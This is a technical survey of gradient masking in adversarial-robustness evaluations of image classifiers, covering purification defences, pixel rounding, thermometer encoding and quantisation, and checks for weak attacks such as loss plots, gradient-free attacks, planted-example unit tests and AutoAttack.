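Adversarial training can cause a network to mask its gradient. The training attack follows the gradient, so the network can lower its training loss either by resisting adversarial examples or by making the gradient misleading. One-step attacks are especially vulnerable to this, but the problem isn't limited to them.

TRADES is a widely used form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the model's probabilities on clean and attacked images. *Auto-ART* cites a 2025 paper by Li and colleagues, which found that TRADES overestimates robustness under some combinations of batch size, learning rate and penalty weight. They proposed adding Gaussian noise to the training data to fix this. The problem seems to depend on these settings, since a published TRADES model in Yu and colleagues' comparison had only about two points less accuracy under AutoAttack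 (53.08%) than under PGD with cross-entropy (55.21%).

In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) found a much more extreme case. They put a small denoising network in front of an already trained classifier and trained only the denoiser, on adversarial examples, for at most one epoch (one pass through the data) at a very low learning rate. The denoiser was fully differentiable and had a skip connection, a direct path from input to output that normally helps gradients flow.

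These are the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 grey levels:

| Attack | Accuracy with the denoiser |
|---|---|
| None | 91% |
| PGD, 50 steps and five restarts | 88% |
| AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks | 75% |
| AutoAttack's gradient-free attack | 1% |
| PGD that skips the denoiser in the backward pass | 0% |

The denoiser barely changed its input, so the last attack could treat it as the identity, as BPDA does. The same training recipe also masked gradients every time on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

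Boytsov and colleagues checked for numerical faults but did not identify the mechanism. The denoiser may stay close to the identity in value but not in slope. For example, x + 0.001 · sin(2000x) never differs from x by more than 0.001, about a quarter of a grey level, but its derivative, 1 + 2cos(2000x), swings between −1 and 3. An attacker who followed that derivative would often move the wrong way, but treating it as 1 would work well.

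Adding randomness then made the gradient-free attack ineffective. Boytsov and colleagues built an ensemble that picks one of three such models at random for each query, using classifiers that were first adversarially trained at ε = 2. The ensemble's accuracy was 90.8% under a combination of AutoAttack's gradient-free attack and its attacks for randomised models, but fell to 18.2% on adversarial examples computed on the classifiers without their denoisers.

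### PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

Some defences run so many differentiable steps that their gradients vanish or explode during backpropagation. Athalye and colleagues covered two of them in a 2018 survey. Both are purification defences, which try to clean an image before classifying it.

Against PixelDefend, Athalye and colleagues used BPDA with the identity and reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 9% at ε = 0.031.

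Defense-GAN has a generator G that turns a short list of numbers z into a picture of a digit. Given an image x, Defense-GAN uses gradient descent to search for the z whose picture G(z) is closest to x, then classifies G(z) instead of x. The attacker would have to differentiate through the whole search.

Reparameterisation avoids this. If g is the defence's cleaning step and f the classifier, the attacker looks for a differentiable function h whose outputs the defence leaves unchanged:

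g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z

The attacker then searches for a z that raises the loss of f(h(z)) while keeping the image h(z) within the perturbation limit. The defence doesn't change images of the form h(z), so the attacker doesn't need its derivative. The tanh change of variables for pixel values works the same way, because it only produces values between 0 and 1, which clipping to that range doesn't alter.

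For Defense-GAN, the natural choice of h is the generator. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's images, so restricting the classifier to such images doesn't make it safe. But the defence's search was imperfect and didn't return those images unchanged, so they had to use BPDA against the real defence, and it succeeded only 45% of the time. Reparameterisation therefore needs a check that the real cleaning step preserves the finished image.

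### Diffusion purification

Newer purification defences use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps. The defence adds noise to the input to drown out the attacker's change, then uses the model to remove the noise. Each step runs a large neural network, and ordinary backpropagation would have to keep the intermediate results of every step in memory.

Early evaluations approximated the gradient instead of computing it in full. According to *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), most defences were evaluated with BPDA as the strongest white-box attack. The evaluation of DiffPure, a well-known defence, instead used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second differential equation, so the gradient's accuracy depends on the numerical solver.

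Checkpointing gives the exact gradient with much less memory. It stores only the image at each step, then recalculates that step's intermediate values when backpropagation reaches it. *DiffAttack* (2023) uses a similar segment-by-segment method. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) combines checkpointing with averaging over the defence's randomness, and finds that the purifiers DiffPure and GDMP are less robust than their designers had claimed.

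Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found that earlier checkpointing code also had faults:

- **Mismatched times.** A standard solver library rounds the time values it uses. Code that didn't allow for this could run the network at slightly different times when it recalculated a step.
- **Missing paths.** Some purifiers use the original image to guide every denoising step. Earlier code left out the gradient through this guidance, which in some recent designs is the only link between the input and the output.
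- **Different noise.** Some code drew new random numbers for the recalculation. This hardly matters for basic purifiers but can bias the gradient of guided ones.
- **Too few draws.** Evaluators often averaged over only a few random runs because they processed them one at a time. Kassis and colleagues ran them in parallel and used up to 128 on CIFAR-10.

With these faults corrected, the purifiers' robust accuracy fell below 17.19% on a strict test, which counts an attack as successful if any of several purifications of the image leads to a wrong answer. This result isn't directly comparable with scores from a single purification, but Kassis and colleagues report that AutoAttack with correct gradients also beat earlier attacks on the single-purification test.

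In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue that averaging the gradient over all purifications can mislead an attack, and they concentrate on the vulnerable purifications instead. Kassis and colleagues disagree. They report an error in DiffHammer's gradient code and find that its selective method did worse than a standard attack with correct gradients. If they are right about the error, DiffHammer's original experiments are weak evidence against averaging.

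Majority voting over several purified copies preserved some robustness against attacks with a perturbation limit. Kassis and colleagues then used smooth, low-frequency changes that affect neighbouring pixels together, which reduced accuracy to about 0% even with voting. These changes are limited by a measure of visual similarity instead of the usual per-pixel limit, so the result doesn't give the defence's robust accuracy at a particular ε.

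*TARO* (2026) confirms that this low-frequency attack reduces a version of DiffPure to 0.0% on CIFAR-10, and reports that its own purifier remains substantially more robust. It also tests the purifier on images made to fool the DiffPure version, but this is a weaker check because a transfer attack doesn't use TARO's own gradient.

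## Whether coarser pixel values make a model more robust

Rounding pixels to a few levels masks the gradient, but it also erases small changes before they reach the classifier, so it could add some real robustness too. Restoring the gradient, usually with BPDA, removes the part of the model's accuracy under attack that came from masking. The difference between the remaining accuracy and that of the same model attacked without rounding shows how much robustness the rounding may have added.

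### When rounding cancels a change

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, write rounding to k evenly spaced levels as

T(x) = ⌊(k − 1)x + 0.5⌋ / (k − 1)

All the values that round to the same level form a bin. If an attacker's change leaves the pixel in its bin, the classifier receives the same value as before. If the change moves the pixel into another bin, the value the classifier receives changes by at least one whole level, which can be much larger than the attacker's change.

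With 1 bit there are two levels, black and white, and one boundary at 0.5. With 3 bits there are eight levels and seven boundaries. This is how many of the 256 stored values an attacker can push across a boundary, moving each by whole grey levels:

| Rounding | ε | Values that can cross | Largest change after rounding, grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 8/255 | 16 (6%), from 120 to 135 | 255 |
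| 1 bit | 0.3 | 152 (59%), from 52 to 203 | 255 |
| 3 bits | 8/255 | 112 (44%) | 36 |
| 3 bits | 0.3 | all 256 | 109 |

The few pixels that cross in the top row (6%) go all the way from black to white or back, so the low percentage is not evidence of strong protection. Suppose an attack brightens every pixel by 8 grey levels and the values are evenly spread. With 3-bit rounding, about 22% of the pixels cross upwards and rise by 36 levels. With 1-bit rounding, about 3% cross and rise by 255. In both cases, the average rise over the whole image is about 8 levels. In a linear model, where every pixel adds its share to the score, the attack would therefore have about the same effect as it would without rounding.

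So rounding protects a model only if its pixels lie far from the rounding boundaries. Handwritten digits nearly meet this condition. For example, a nearly black pixel with a value of 10 out of 255 still becomes black under 1-bit rounding at ε = 0.3. At ε = 0.5, every pixel can reach the boundary.

### A certificate for handwritten digits

Chen and colleagues attacked MNIST classifiers with 100 steps of BPDA at ε = 0.3. Rounding pixels to two levels raised an ordinary network's accuracy under attack from 0% to 75.39% and lowered its clean accuracy only from 99.17% to 98.76%. For an adversarially trained network, rounding raised accuracy under attack from 92.72% to 97.32%.

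These figures are only upper bounds, so Chen and colleagues also computed a lower bound, which needs no gradient:

1. For each pixel, list the levels it can reach within ε.
2. Form every image that these choices allow.
3. Run the classifier on all of them, and certify the digit if every answer is correct.

An attacker cannot make the classifier see any image outside this list. If n pixels can cross, though, the list has 2ⁿ images. Chen and colleagues gave up on a digit above 2³⁰ images, about a billion, at the smaller limits and above 2²⁵ at the largest. These are the results for 10,000 test digits:

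| ε | Certified | At least one wrong answer | Too many images to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.1% | 1.9% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 96.43% | 2.27% | 1.3% |
| 0.15 | 69.01% | 1.81% | 29.18% |
| 0.2 | 24.96% | 0.66% | 74.38% |
| 0.3 | 4.31% | 0.02% | 95.67% |

At ε = 0.1, the certificate beat the best earlier one, 94.18%, which required a much more elaborate method. At ε = 0.3 it is very loose, and the true accuracy could be anywhere between 4.31% and the roughly 97% that remained under BPDA. About 47 of a typical digit's 784 pixels can cross the threshold, apparently at this limit, which allows 2⁴⁷, or over 100 trillion, possible images.

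The clean accuracy of 98.1% suggests that Chen and colleagues certified the adversarially trained network. That network was probably quite robust at ε = 0.1 without rounding, so the certificate shows that rounding makes the robustness provable, but not how much robustness it adds. The ordinary network's rise from 0% to 75% under BPDA is better evidence of that.

### The two conditions

According to Chen and colleagues, rounding pixel values succeeds as a defence only if the levels are far enough apart that an attack cannot move pixels between them (separability) and a classifier can still recognise the rounded images (representativity).

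They also prove a result for idealised images. Each pixel starts at one of a few true levels, which are at least Γ apart, and noise shifts it by at most Γ/8. The defence estimates the levels from training images, and with high probability each estimate is within some distance ν of the truth. The proof requires ν to be less than Γ/16 and lets the attacker move each pixel by up to 5ν. Adding the noise, the attack and the error in the estimate, a pixel's distance from its own estimated level is less than

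Γ/8 + 5Γ/16 + Γ/16 = Γ/2

Every other estimated level is more than Γ/2 away, so the pixel always rounds to the correct one. The classifier then only needs to be robust to errors of ν in the levels, a fifth of the change the attacker is allowed to make.

For black and white, Γ is 1, and the proof can cover changes of up to about 0.31. Real digits have grey pixels along the edges of the strokes, and these violate the proof's assumption about noise. They can switch between black and white, which limits what the proof can certify.

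### Why photographs are different

The CIFAR-10 training photographs contain about 4 million distinct colours, with no clear gaps between clusters. A few widely spaced levels merge colours that the classifier needs to tell apart, while many levels put a boundary close to almost every pixel. Chen and colleagues retrained CIFAR-10 networks on rounded images and attacked them with BPDA, using ε = 2 grey levels for ordinary training and ε = 8 for adversarial training:

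| Levels per colour value | Ordinary: clean | Ordinary: attacked | Adversarial: clean | Adversarial: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.38% | 46.44% | 78.35% | 38.32% |
| 8 | 92.27% | 28.13% | 87.24% | 46.89% |
| 32 | 94.81% | 6.10% | 87.60% | 47.13% |
| 256 (no rounding) | 95.01% | 4.20% | 87.25% | 45.50% |

Rounding pixels to two levels made the adversarially trained network less robust. Finer rounding raised its accuracy under attack by less than two points, which a slightly poorer gradient could explain. For the ordinary network, rounding to two levels seems to have raised accuracy under attack by 42 points, but only against changes of two grey levels, and it lowered clean accuracy by 15 points.

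Some of that gain may still come from gradient masking. At ε = 2, only four of the 256 possible stored values are close enough to the single boundary to cross it. If an image's 3,072 values are spread evenly across those levels, about 48 of them can cross, and each one that does jumps by the full range. BPDA estimates the effect of a small change, so it predicts the effect of such a jump poorly. Better tests would be an attack that chooses among pixel levels directly, as the Gumbel-Softmax attack does, or a greedy search over those 48 values.

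Choosing the levels to suit the data didn't solve the problem. Chen and colleagues built palettes from the most common colours in the training images, removing the neighbours of each colour they chose. With 300 colours, the CIFAR-10 networks had 20.5% accuracy under attack after ordinary retraining and 46.6% after adversarial retraining. From their figures, a pixel in the median image could reach between four and five of the 300 colours on average. The chosen colours lay along the line from black through grey to white, where the pixels are densest, so they represented strong colours badly.

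*Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks* (2026) reports the same trade-off in models that look up binary patterns in tables instead of multiplying by weights. A few evenly spaced thresholds are relatively stable, but thresholds fitted to the data can be so close together that a small change to the input crosses several.

Rounding pixel values does not reliably make a model more robust on simple images either. Fashion-MNIST has small greyscale images of clothing in the same format as the MNIST digits. At ε = 0.1, rounding to two levels raised an ordinary network's accuracy under attack from 0% to 38.07%, but lowered its clean accuracy from 91.18% to 77.18%. For an adversarially trained network, rounding without retraining lowered accuracy under attack from 71.53% to 66.52%.

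On ImageNet, the adversarially trained network went from 5.2% to 12.9% with eight levels at ε = 4. The ordinary network went from 27.5% to 30.8% at ε = 1. Chen and colleagues attacked the ordinary network with a single step, so neither of its figures is strong evidence of its true robustness.

### Thermometer encoding

Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018), in *Thermometer Encoding*, changed how the network receives the rounded value. Their encoding replaces each colour value x with l binary numbers, where

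τ(x)ₖ = 1 if x > k/l, and 0 otherwise

With ten levels, a pixel value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000 because it exceeds the thresholds 0.1 to 0.6. This encoding was meant to break the model's nearly linear behaviour, which, in Goodfellow's account, lets many tiny changes add up.

The bins are similar to those of ordinary rounding. A pixel at 0.66 is about 10 grey levels below the next threshold, so a perturbation of ε = 8 can't move it into another bin. But about 56% of stored values are close enough to a threshold for that perturbation to push them across it.

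Ordinary PGD can't run on binary inputs, so Buckman and colleagues designed logit-space projected gradient ascent to attack them. A CIFAR-10 network with the encoding alone kept 50% accuracy under this attack at ε = 0.031, or about 8 grey levels. Adding adversarial training with the same attack raised accuracy to 79.16%, compared with 50.00% for the best earlier defence.

Their results already contained a warning sign. Adversarial examples computed on a different network that lacked the encoding reduced accuracy to 67%. An attack with full access to the model should have reduced accuracy at least as much, but accuracy stayed at about 80%.

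Athalye and colleagues used BPDA, with a ramp as the substitute for each threshold:

min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1)

Rounding this ramp up gives the encoding exactly. (Their paper has it rounded down, which must be a slip, since that would give zero almost everywhere.) At 0.66, the ramp's slope is 1 for the six thresholds below the pixel and 0 for those above. It therefore ignores the threshold at 0.7, the next one that a brighter pixel would cross, but the attack worked anyway:

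| CIFAR-10 network, ε = 0.031 | Original attack | BPDA |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding alone | 50% | 0% |
| Encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |

Without adversarial training, accuracy fell to 1% at half the perturbation limit, so the encoding gave no measurable protection on its own. With adversarial training, at least 50 of the 80 percentage points of accuracy came from masking. The model kept the remaining 30% under BPDA, but Mądry's adversarial training reached roughly 50% without the encoding (47% in the survey's own measurement).

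Athalye and colleagues blame the attack used in training, saying the network learned to resist a comparatively weak attack and couldn't resist a stronger one. If so, the encoding reduced robustness by making adversarial training less effective, and training with BPDA examples might recover some of it. Even then, there would be no evidence that the encoding helps.

### Coarse inputs for large vision models

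Rounding has come back as a defence for large pretrained models, which are expensive to retrain. *Dithering Defense* tested it on DINOv2, a general-purpose image model, at ε = 3 grey levels. With three levels per colour value, only about 5% of stored values can cross a boundary. These are classification accuracies when the attacker ignores the defence; SIA is an attack that averages gradients over randomly transformed copies of the image:

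| Defence | Clean | PGD | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.89% | 0.00% | 0.39% |
| Rounding to three levels | 85.85% | 80.08% | 65.66% |
| Blur only | 90.83% | 88.60% | 69.72% |
| Dithering to three levels, then blur | 90.83% | 88.99% | 79.55% |

Blur does not sort pixel values into bins, yet it did better than plain rounding in every column. The scores mostly measure how well an attack made for the undefended model still works after the image is changed, which is a much easier test for a defence than an attack designed for it.

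The paper also tests an adaptive attack, which rounds the image at each step and uses the straight-through estimator. This lowered the accuracy in the last row only from 79.55% to 77.33%, which the paper takes as confirmation of robustness under worst-case conditions. That conclusion seems premature. When the attack simulated the defence's own three levels at every step, accuracy rose to 89.91%, almost the clean figure. Using knowledge of the defence should not make an attack weaker, so the gradient was probably poor. The paper's explanation, that constant rounding constrains the search too much, also describes a fault in the attack. The attack as described also omits the blur, although blur has an exact derivative. The true robust accuracy could therefore be far below 77%.

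### Rounding inside the network

Rounding a network's internal values works the same way as rounding pixels, except that the network may have amplified a change by the time it reaches the later layers. Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, compared a CIFAR-10 network's first-layer outputs for clean and attacked images. Rounding these outputs to 3 bits reduced the relative difference when ε was small, but increased it once ε exceeded 3 grey levels.

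With a one-step attack at ε = 8, accuracy fell from 39.3% at full precision to 30.2% at 5 bits and 14.1% at 3 bits. Lin and colleagues then trained networks with a penalty that limits how much each layer can amplify a change in its input. With the strongest penalty, accuracy was 49.1% at full precision and between 49.8% and 51.8% with rounding, so most of the gain came from the penalty. A one-step attack is also weak evidence of robustness.

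Training also matters more than bit width in *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025), which tests low-bit networks against adversarial patches. At 2 bits, its training method reduced the attack's success rate to 23.7%, beating two other defences at the same precision by over 20% and 50%.

At 8 bits, the usual precision for small devices, rounding may make almost no difference to robustness. Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, tested networks that classify brain-wave recordings (EEG). Under PGD, one network had 22.83% accuracy at full precision, 22.57% when they converted it to 8 bits after training, and 22.52% when they fine-tuned it with the rounding in place. Attacks computed on either the full-precision network or an 8-bit version worked almost as well on the other. Their gradients also pointed in nearly the same direction (cosine similarity 0.998), so the rounding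 had neither masked the gradient nor protected the model.

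## Testing whether measured robustness is real

The robust accuracy measured after repairing the gradient still depends on how good the attack was. Several tests can expose a weak attack. The easiest compare results from attacks the evaluator has probably already run. Plots of the loss, attacks that don't use the model's own gradient, and a trial on a model with planted adversarial examples take more work. An attack designed for the particular defence takes the most work and usually reveals the most. Passing all of these tests doesn't prove that an attack is strong enough.

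### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masking, because a properly working attack should not produce them:

| Warning sign | Why it should not happen |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats an iterative one | The iterative attack can correct its course after each step |
| An attack without access to the model's internals beats one with access | The attacker with access could run the other attack too |
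| An attack with no limit succeeds on fewer than 100% of images | It could turn any image into one from another class |
| Random search finds adversarial examples where the gradient finds none | Random directions are far less efficient |
| A larger limit does not raise the success rate | It allows every change that the smaller limit allowed |

For the random search, they suggest trying 100,000 or more points within the limit. Such a search is weak. In a linear model with 3,072 inputs of equal weight, following the gradient changes the score by 3,072 units. A random direction typically changes it by √3,072, or about 55, because most of the contributions cancel. The best of 100,000 random tries reaches about 240, or 8% of what the gradient achieves. The evaluator therefore learns very little if random search fails, but if it succeeds where PGD fails, adversarial examples must be common and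 PGD must be badly broken.

The third and fifth signs are the easiest to check, since they only require running the same attack at other limits. *Busting the Paper Ballot* did this with a ResNet-20 trained on artificial borderline marks as well as clearly filled and empty bubbles. The table shows its accuracy on 1,000 clear examples, half of them marked and half empty:

| ε, grey levels | PGD, cross-entropy | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, margin loss |
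|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16.6% | 16.8% | 0% |
| 8 | 16.6% | 30.4% | 0% |
| 16 | 16.6% | 64.7% | 0% |
| 255 | 16.6% | 64.4% | 0% |

At ε = 255, the attacker can replace an empty bubble with a filled one, yet the network's accuracy under PGD was still 16.6%. In a separate check, the network's gradient was zero at PGD's first step for 179 of 1,000 bubbles. PGD therefore probably succeeded on nearly every image it could change. APGD became less effective as ε grew, perhaps because its first steps are proportional to ε and moved more images into regions where the gradient is zero.

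Another network in the study, a VGG-16, had 0% accuracy at ε = 64 and 45.3% at ε = 255. The second figure can't be right, because the images that fooled the network at 64 are also allowed at 255. When accuracy rises with ε, an evaluator can reuse the successful images from the smaller limit, but the attack still needs repair.

The first sign appeared in the ResNet-20 trained without the borderline marks, which kept 100% accuracy under both APGD and PGD at ε = 255. A one-step attack with the same limit reduced it to 0%. If that attack had received the same zero gradient as the iterative attacks, it wouldn't have changed the image either, so the gradients must have differed. The comparison shows that there is a fault but doesn't identify it.

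### Why passing the checklist proves little

Many papers have treated the absence of all five signs as proof that a defence doesn't mask its gradient. Athalye and colleagues had warned that the list might not cover every case, and *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents a counterexample.

The defence, Parametric Noise Injection, adds fresh Gaussian noise to a network's weights on every run and learns how strong the noise should be. It also uses adversarial training. Its designers had reported that it showed none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with and without the noise on 100 ImageNet classes, then attacked it at ε = 4 grey levels. PGD took ten steps from each of five random starts, and the averaged attacks used 25 draws of the noise per step:

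| Attack | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.12% | 82.02% |
| One step | 61.72% | 71.24% |
| PGD | 50.94% | 60.60% |
| One step, averaged | – | 60.64% |
| PGD, averaged | – | 44.50% |

The noise seemed to add almost 10 points of robustness under ordinary PGD, but with averaging, the noisy network was over 6 points less robust than the plain one. Networks with the noise added in four other ways were also less robust than the plain network. A vision transformer, tested on all 1,000 classes, showed the same pattern on a smaller scale: 27.24% without noise, 31.07% with noise under ordinary PGD, and 25.90% with noise under PGD with averaging.

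The noise made each gradient less accurate without making it useless. PGD still beat the one-step attack, and a weakened attack can still succeed more often as the limit grows. The five signs work well for detecting an attack that has failed, but they may not reveal one that is only weakened. A model can also mask its gradient and still have some real robustness, as the noisy network's remaining 44.50% shows. That robustness probably came from adversarial training.

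Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an averaged attack to the checklist, but they don't claim that this would make it complete. It wouldn't help with a model that has no randomness, for example. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* ran several of the checks on CIFAR-10 models without random defences, and three of them had much lower accuracy under AutoAttack than under PGD. These are accuracies at ε = 8 grey levels, except where the attack had no limit:

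| Training method | One step | PGD | SPSA, gradient-free | PGD, no limit | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient clipping | 54.0% | 11.5% | 41.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 76.0% | 73.5% | 73.0% | 4.0% | 39.0% |
| Feature scattering | 71.5% | 67.5% | 67.0% | 0% | 39.0% |

PGD beat the one-step attack on all three. SPSA beat PGD by only half a point on two of them, a difference too small to be meaningful because the figures seem to come from about 200 images or fewer. Only adversarial interpolation failed the test without a limit.

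How much accuracy changed with ε was more revealing than whether it rose or fell. When ε doubled to 16 grey levels, accuracy under PGD fell by only 3.5 points for adversarial interpolation and 6 for feature scattering, but by 26 to 34 points for the nine other published defences compared. An evaluator should therefore plot accuracy against ε, from zero up to a limit large enough for an attack to succeed on every image, and treat a long flat stretch as suspicious even if the curve never rises.

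### Plotting the loss

A plot of the loss around an image can show why an attack gets stuck. The simplest version follows the gradient's direction away from the image and records the loss at regular distances. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* found three typical shapes:

- In an undefended network, the loss rises quickly and stays high.
- In a robust network, it rises slowly.
- In a network that masks its gradient, it rises sharply very close to the image and then falls again.

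In the third case, the gradient correctly points up a small hill, but a one-step attack jumps over it. An iterative attack with smaller steps may get stuck on top.

A surface plot adds a second direction. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* used one direction d₁ that led towards a known adversarial example and a random direction d₂ at right angles to it, then plotted the loss at

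x + α · d₁ + β · d₂

for a range of α and β. A grid of 41 × 41 points takes 1,681 runs of the model, a small cost compared with a full attack. For a randomised defence, the evaluator should make the plot three times: with the randomness on, with the random choices fixed, and with the loss averaged over many draws. In that evaluation, fixing the randomness removed most of the spikes, while averaging brought out a more stable overall shape but left small ones. This told the evaluators that following the gradient from a single draw had little hope of success and that averaging should help.

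The grid spacing must also suit the defence, because if the model rounds its input, a grid finer than the rounding will show flat steps everywhere. Even a smooth plot shows only two directions out of 3,072, so it can't rule out a better attack direction. The evaluator may also not have an adversarial example yet from which to choose d₁. In that case, they can use one from a transfer attack, or the direction in which the best failed attack moved the image.

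Plots are hard to compare across models, so *Measuring the False Sense of Security* also proposes numerical measures. One is the cosine similarity between the change made by a one-step attack and the change made by ten steps of PGD. It is near 1 if the two changes have almost the same direction and near 0 if their directions are unrelated. At ε = 8, the nine ordinary published defences scored between 0.65 and 0.77, feature scattering 0.48 and adversarial interpolation 0.45. A normally trained ResNet-18 scored 0.06, even though PGD fooled it every time. The similarity measures how sharply the loss curves, so a low score suggests masking only if the model also appears robust.

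Smooth progress during an attack doesn't prove that measured robustness is real either. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) recorded every PGD step on 3,000 Fashion-MNIST images per model. Average loss curves and the agreement between successive gradients looked much the same for adversarially trained networks whose robust accuracies differed substantially. The number of steps before the first wrong answer distinguished the networks better. The paper tested only one small network design, but the warning is reasonable because a steadily rising loss doesn't show how far the loss could have risen.

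### Transfer attacks and gradient-free attacks

A transfer attack makes adversarial images using the gradient of a substitute model, then tries them on the defended model. Two especially useful substitutes are the same network without the defence and the defended network with one suspect part replaced by something simpler. If images made on the substitute fool the defended model more often than images made on the defended model itself, the defended model's gradient is masked. Thermometer encoding failed this test in the paper that introduced it. A failed transfer attack is weak evidence of robustness, since the two models may have different weaknesses.

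Gradient-free attacks don't need a second model. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compared PGD with SPSA, which estimates gradients from the model's outputs, on a wide range of classifiers. Kernel machines classify an image by its similarity to the training images. Some tested models approximate this with random features. They compute thousands of random weighted sums of the pixels, apply a periodic function such as cosine to each, and combine the results with learned weights.

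Two versions of this design differed in how they drew the random weights. The Gaussian version behaved as it should, and the Laplacian version did not:

| ε, grey levels | Gaussian: PGD | Gaussian: SPSA | Laplacian: PGD | Laplacian: SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.6% | 85.7% | 87.2% | 77.1% |
| 8 | 42.9% | 49.2% | 84.6% | 30.1% |
| 20 | 6.9% | 16.0% | 81.1% | 8.6% |
| 55 | 0% | 0.1% | 59.4% | 8.0% |

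The Gaussian model classified clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and the Laplacian model classified Japanese characters (KMNIST), so the two models can be compared only on which attack was stronger. On the Gaussian model, PGD was always at least as strong as SPSA. On the Laplacian model at ε = 8, accuracy was 84.6% under PGD and 30.1% under SPSA.

Yadav and colleagues attribute the masking to the Laplacian version's random weights, which come from a Cauchy distribution and are occasionally enormous. For a single pixel x, the feature cos(1000x) stays between −1 and 1, but its slope reaches 1,000 and it completes a full wave every 1.6 grey levels. A few such features can dominate the gradient, although each has little effect on the output over the distance an attack moves. SPSA compares the outputs at two points some distance apart, so a fast wave can add no more than its small height to the difference.

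If SPSA does better than PGD, that is strong evidence that the model masks its gradient. SPSA doing worse is much weaker evidence that a model doesn't, because SPSA is an inefficient attack and failed along with PGD on the adversarial interpolation model.

The two attacks can also fail for the same reason. Yadav and colleagues used cross-entropy in every attack. When a model is very confident, this loss can round to exactly 0 while backpropagation still returns a tiny gradient. An attack that compares loss values then gets the same value for different images. A gradient-free attack is therefore a better check if it uses the margin between logits.

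### Planting adversarial examples

The tests so far compare attacks with each other. A direct test needs a model that is known to have adversarial examples, and Zimmermann and colleagues showed how to build one from the defence itself in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022). They call it a unit test, after the small checks that programmers write for individual pieces of code. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* describes the procedure:

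1. Take the trained, defended model and discard its final layer.
2. Train a new final layer with two output classes. Arrange it so that every test image falls in the first class but has a nearby image, within the limit, in the second.
3. Adjust the new layer so that random search doesn't find these planted images too easily.
4. Run the original attack, unchanged, and count how often it finds an image in the second class.

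The new classes don't need to mean anything, because the test evaluates the attack. The modified model keeps everything before the final layer that might mask the gradient, such as rounding, noise or a cleaning step. If the attack misses an adversarial example that is certain to exist in this model, its failure on the original model can't support a claim that none exists there.

The original attack on "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" passed only 60% of these tests, but this pass rate can't be used to correct the measured robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the attack lowered accuracy from 88.9% to 61.8%, a drop of about 27 points. If it had found 60% of all vulnerable images, the full drop would be about 45 points and the true accuracy about 44%. A better attack lowered accuracy to 11%. The real adversarial examples were evidently harder for the original attack to find than the planted ones.

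For the same reason, passing every unit test is only a minimum requirement. The new final layer may be easier to attack than the old one, and the test can't detect masking in the part it replaces.

### What AutoAttack covers

Many papers rely on AutoAttack, the fixed set of attacks by Croce and Hein, for their headline figure. Its standard version has four parts:

- APGD with cross-entropy, which adjusts its own step size. This protects against a badly chosen one.
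- APGD with the DLR loss, aimed at one wrong class after another. This protects against saturation and against loss terms that cancel.
- FAB, which searches for the nearest point where the predicted class changes, instead of raising a loss within a fixed limit.
- Square Attack, which changes random square patches and keeps those that help. It uses no gradient, so it can succeed where the other three fail.

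An image counts as robust only if it survives all four of AutoAttack's attacks. This makes AutoAttack a good common standard, and it needs almost no tuning. But it can be slow. In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) report that running it on 1,000 images took about 5.4 hours for one large ImageNet model on a single H100 graphics processor.

AutoAttack treats every model the same way, so it doesn't substitute a surrogate for a defence's rounding step or leave out parts that an attacker could remove while computing the gradient. Of its attacks, only Square Attack works without a gradient, and randomness in the defence can interfere with it. A version for randomised models averages the gradient over several draws, but some defences may need far more.

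AutoAttack is a demanding first test. Failing it refutes a defence's claim to robustness, but if the defence survives, the evaluator still has to ask what an attacker who had read the code would do differently.

### Breaking "Ensemble Everything Everywhere"

Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed this defence in 2024 and reported 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training. The defence looked promising because its clean accuracy was high, it needed only one run of the network per image, and it had withstood AutoAttack.

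The defence makes several copies of the image at different resolutions, adds random noise to each and feeds them all to the network together. It then attaches a small classifier to each of several layers inside the network and combines their answers with a rule called CrossMax:

1. In each layer's list of scores, subtract the highest score, so that the layer's favourite class gets 0.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives it.
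3. For each class, output the third-highest score among the layers.

With three layers and three classes, it works like this:

| | Cat | Dog | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, raw scores | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Layer 2, raw scores | 5 | 7 | −2 |
| Layer 3, raw scores | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Layer 1, after both subtractions | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Layer 2, after both subtractions | −2 | 0 | −4 |
| Layer 3, after both subtractions | 0 | −3 | −1 |
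| Third-highest | −2 | −3 | −4 |

The model's answer is "cat". The rule is meant to stop one fooled layer from determining the result, but it also discards most of the gradient. The output for "cat" comes from layer 2 and the output for "dog" from layer 3, so a small change in layer 1's cat or dog score affects neither. When the image changes enough that a different layer's score ranks third, the gradient changes direction abruptly. This is probably how CrossMax masks the gradient.

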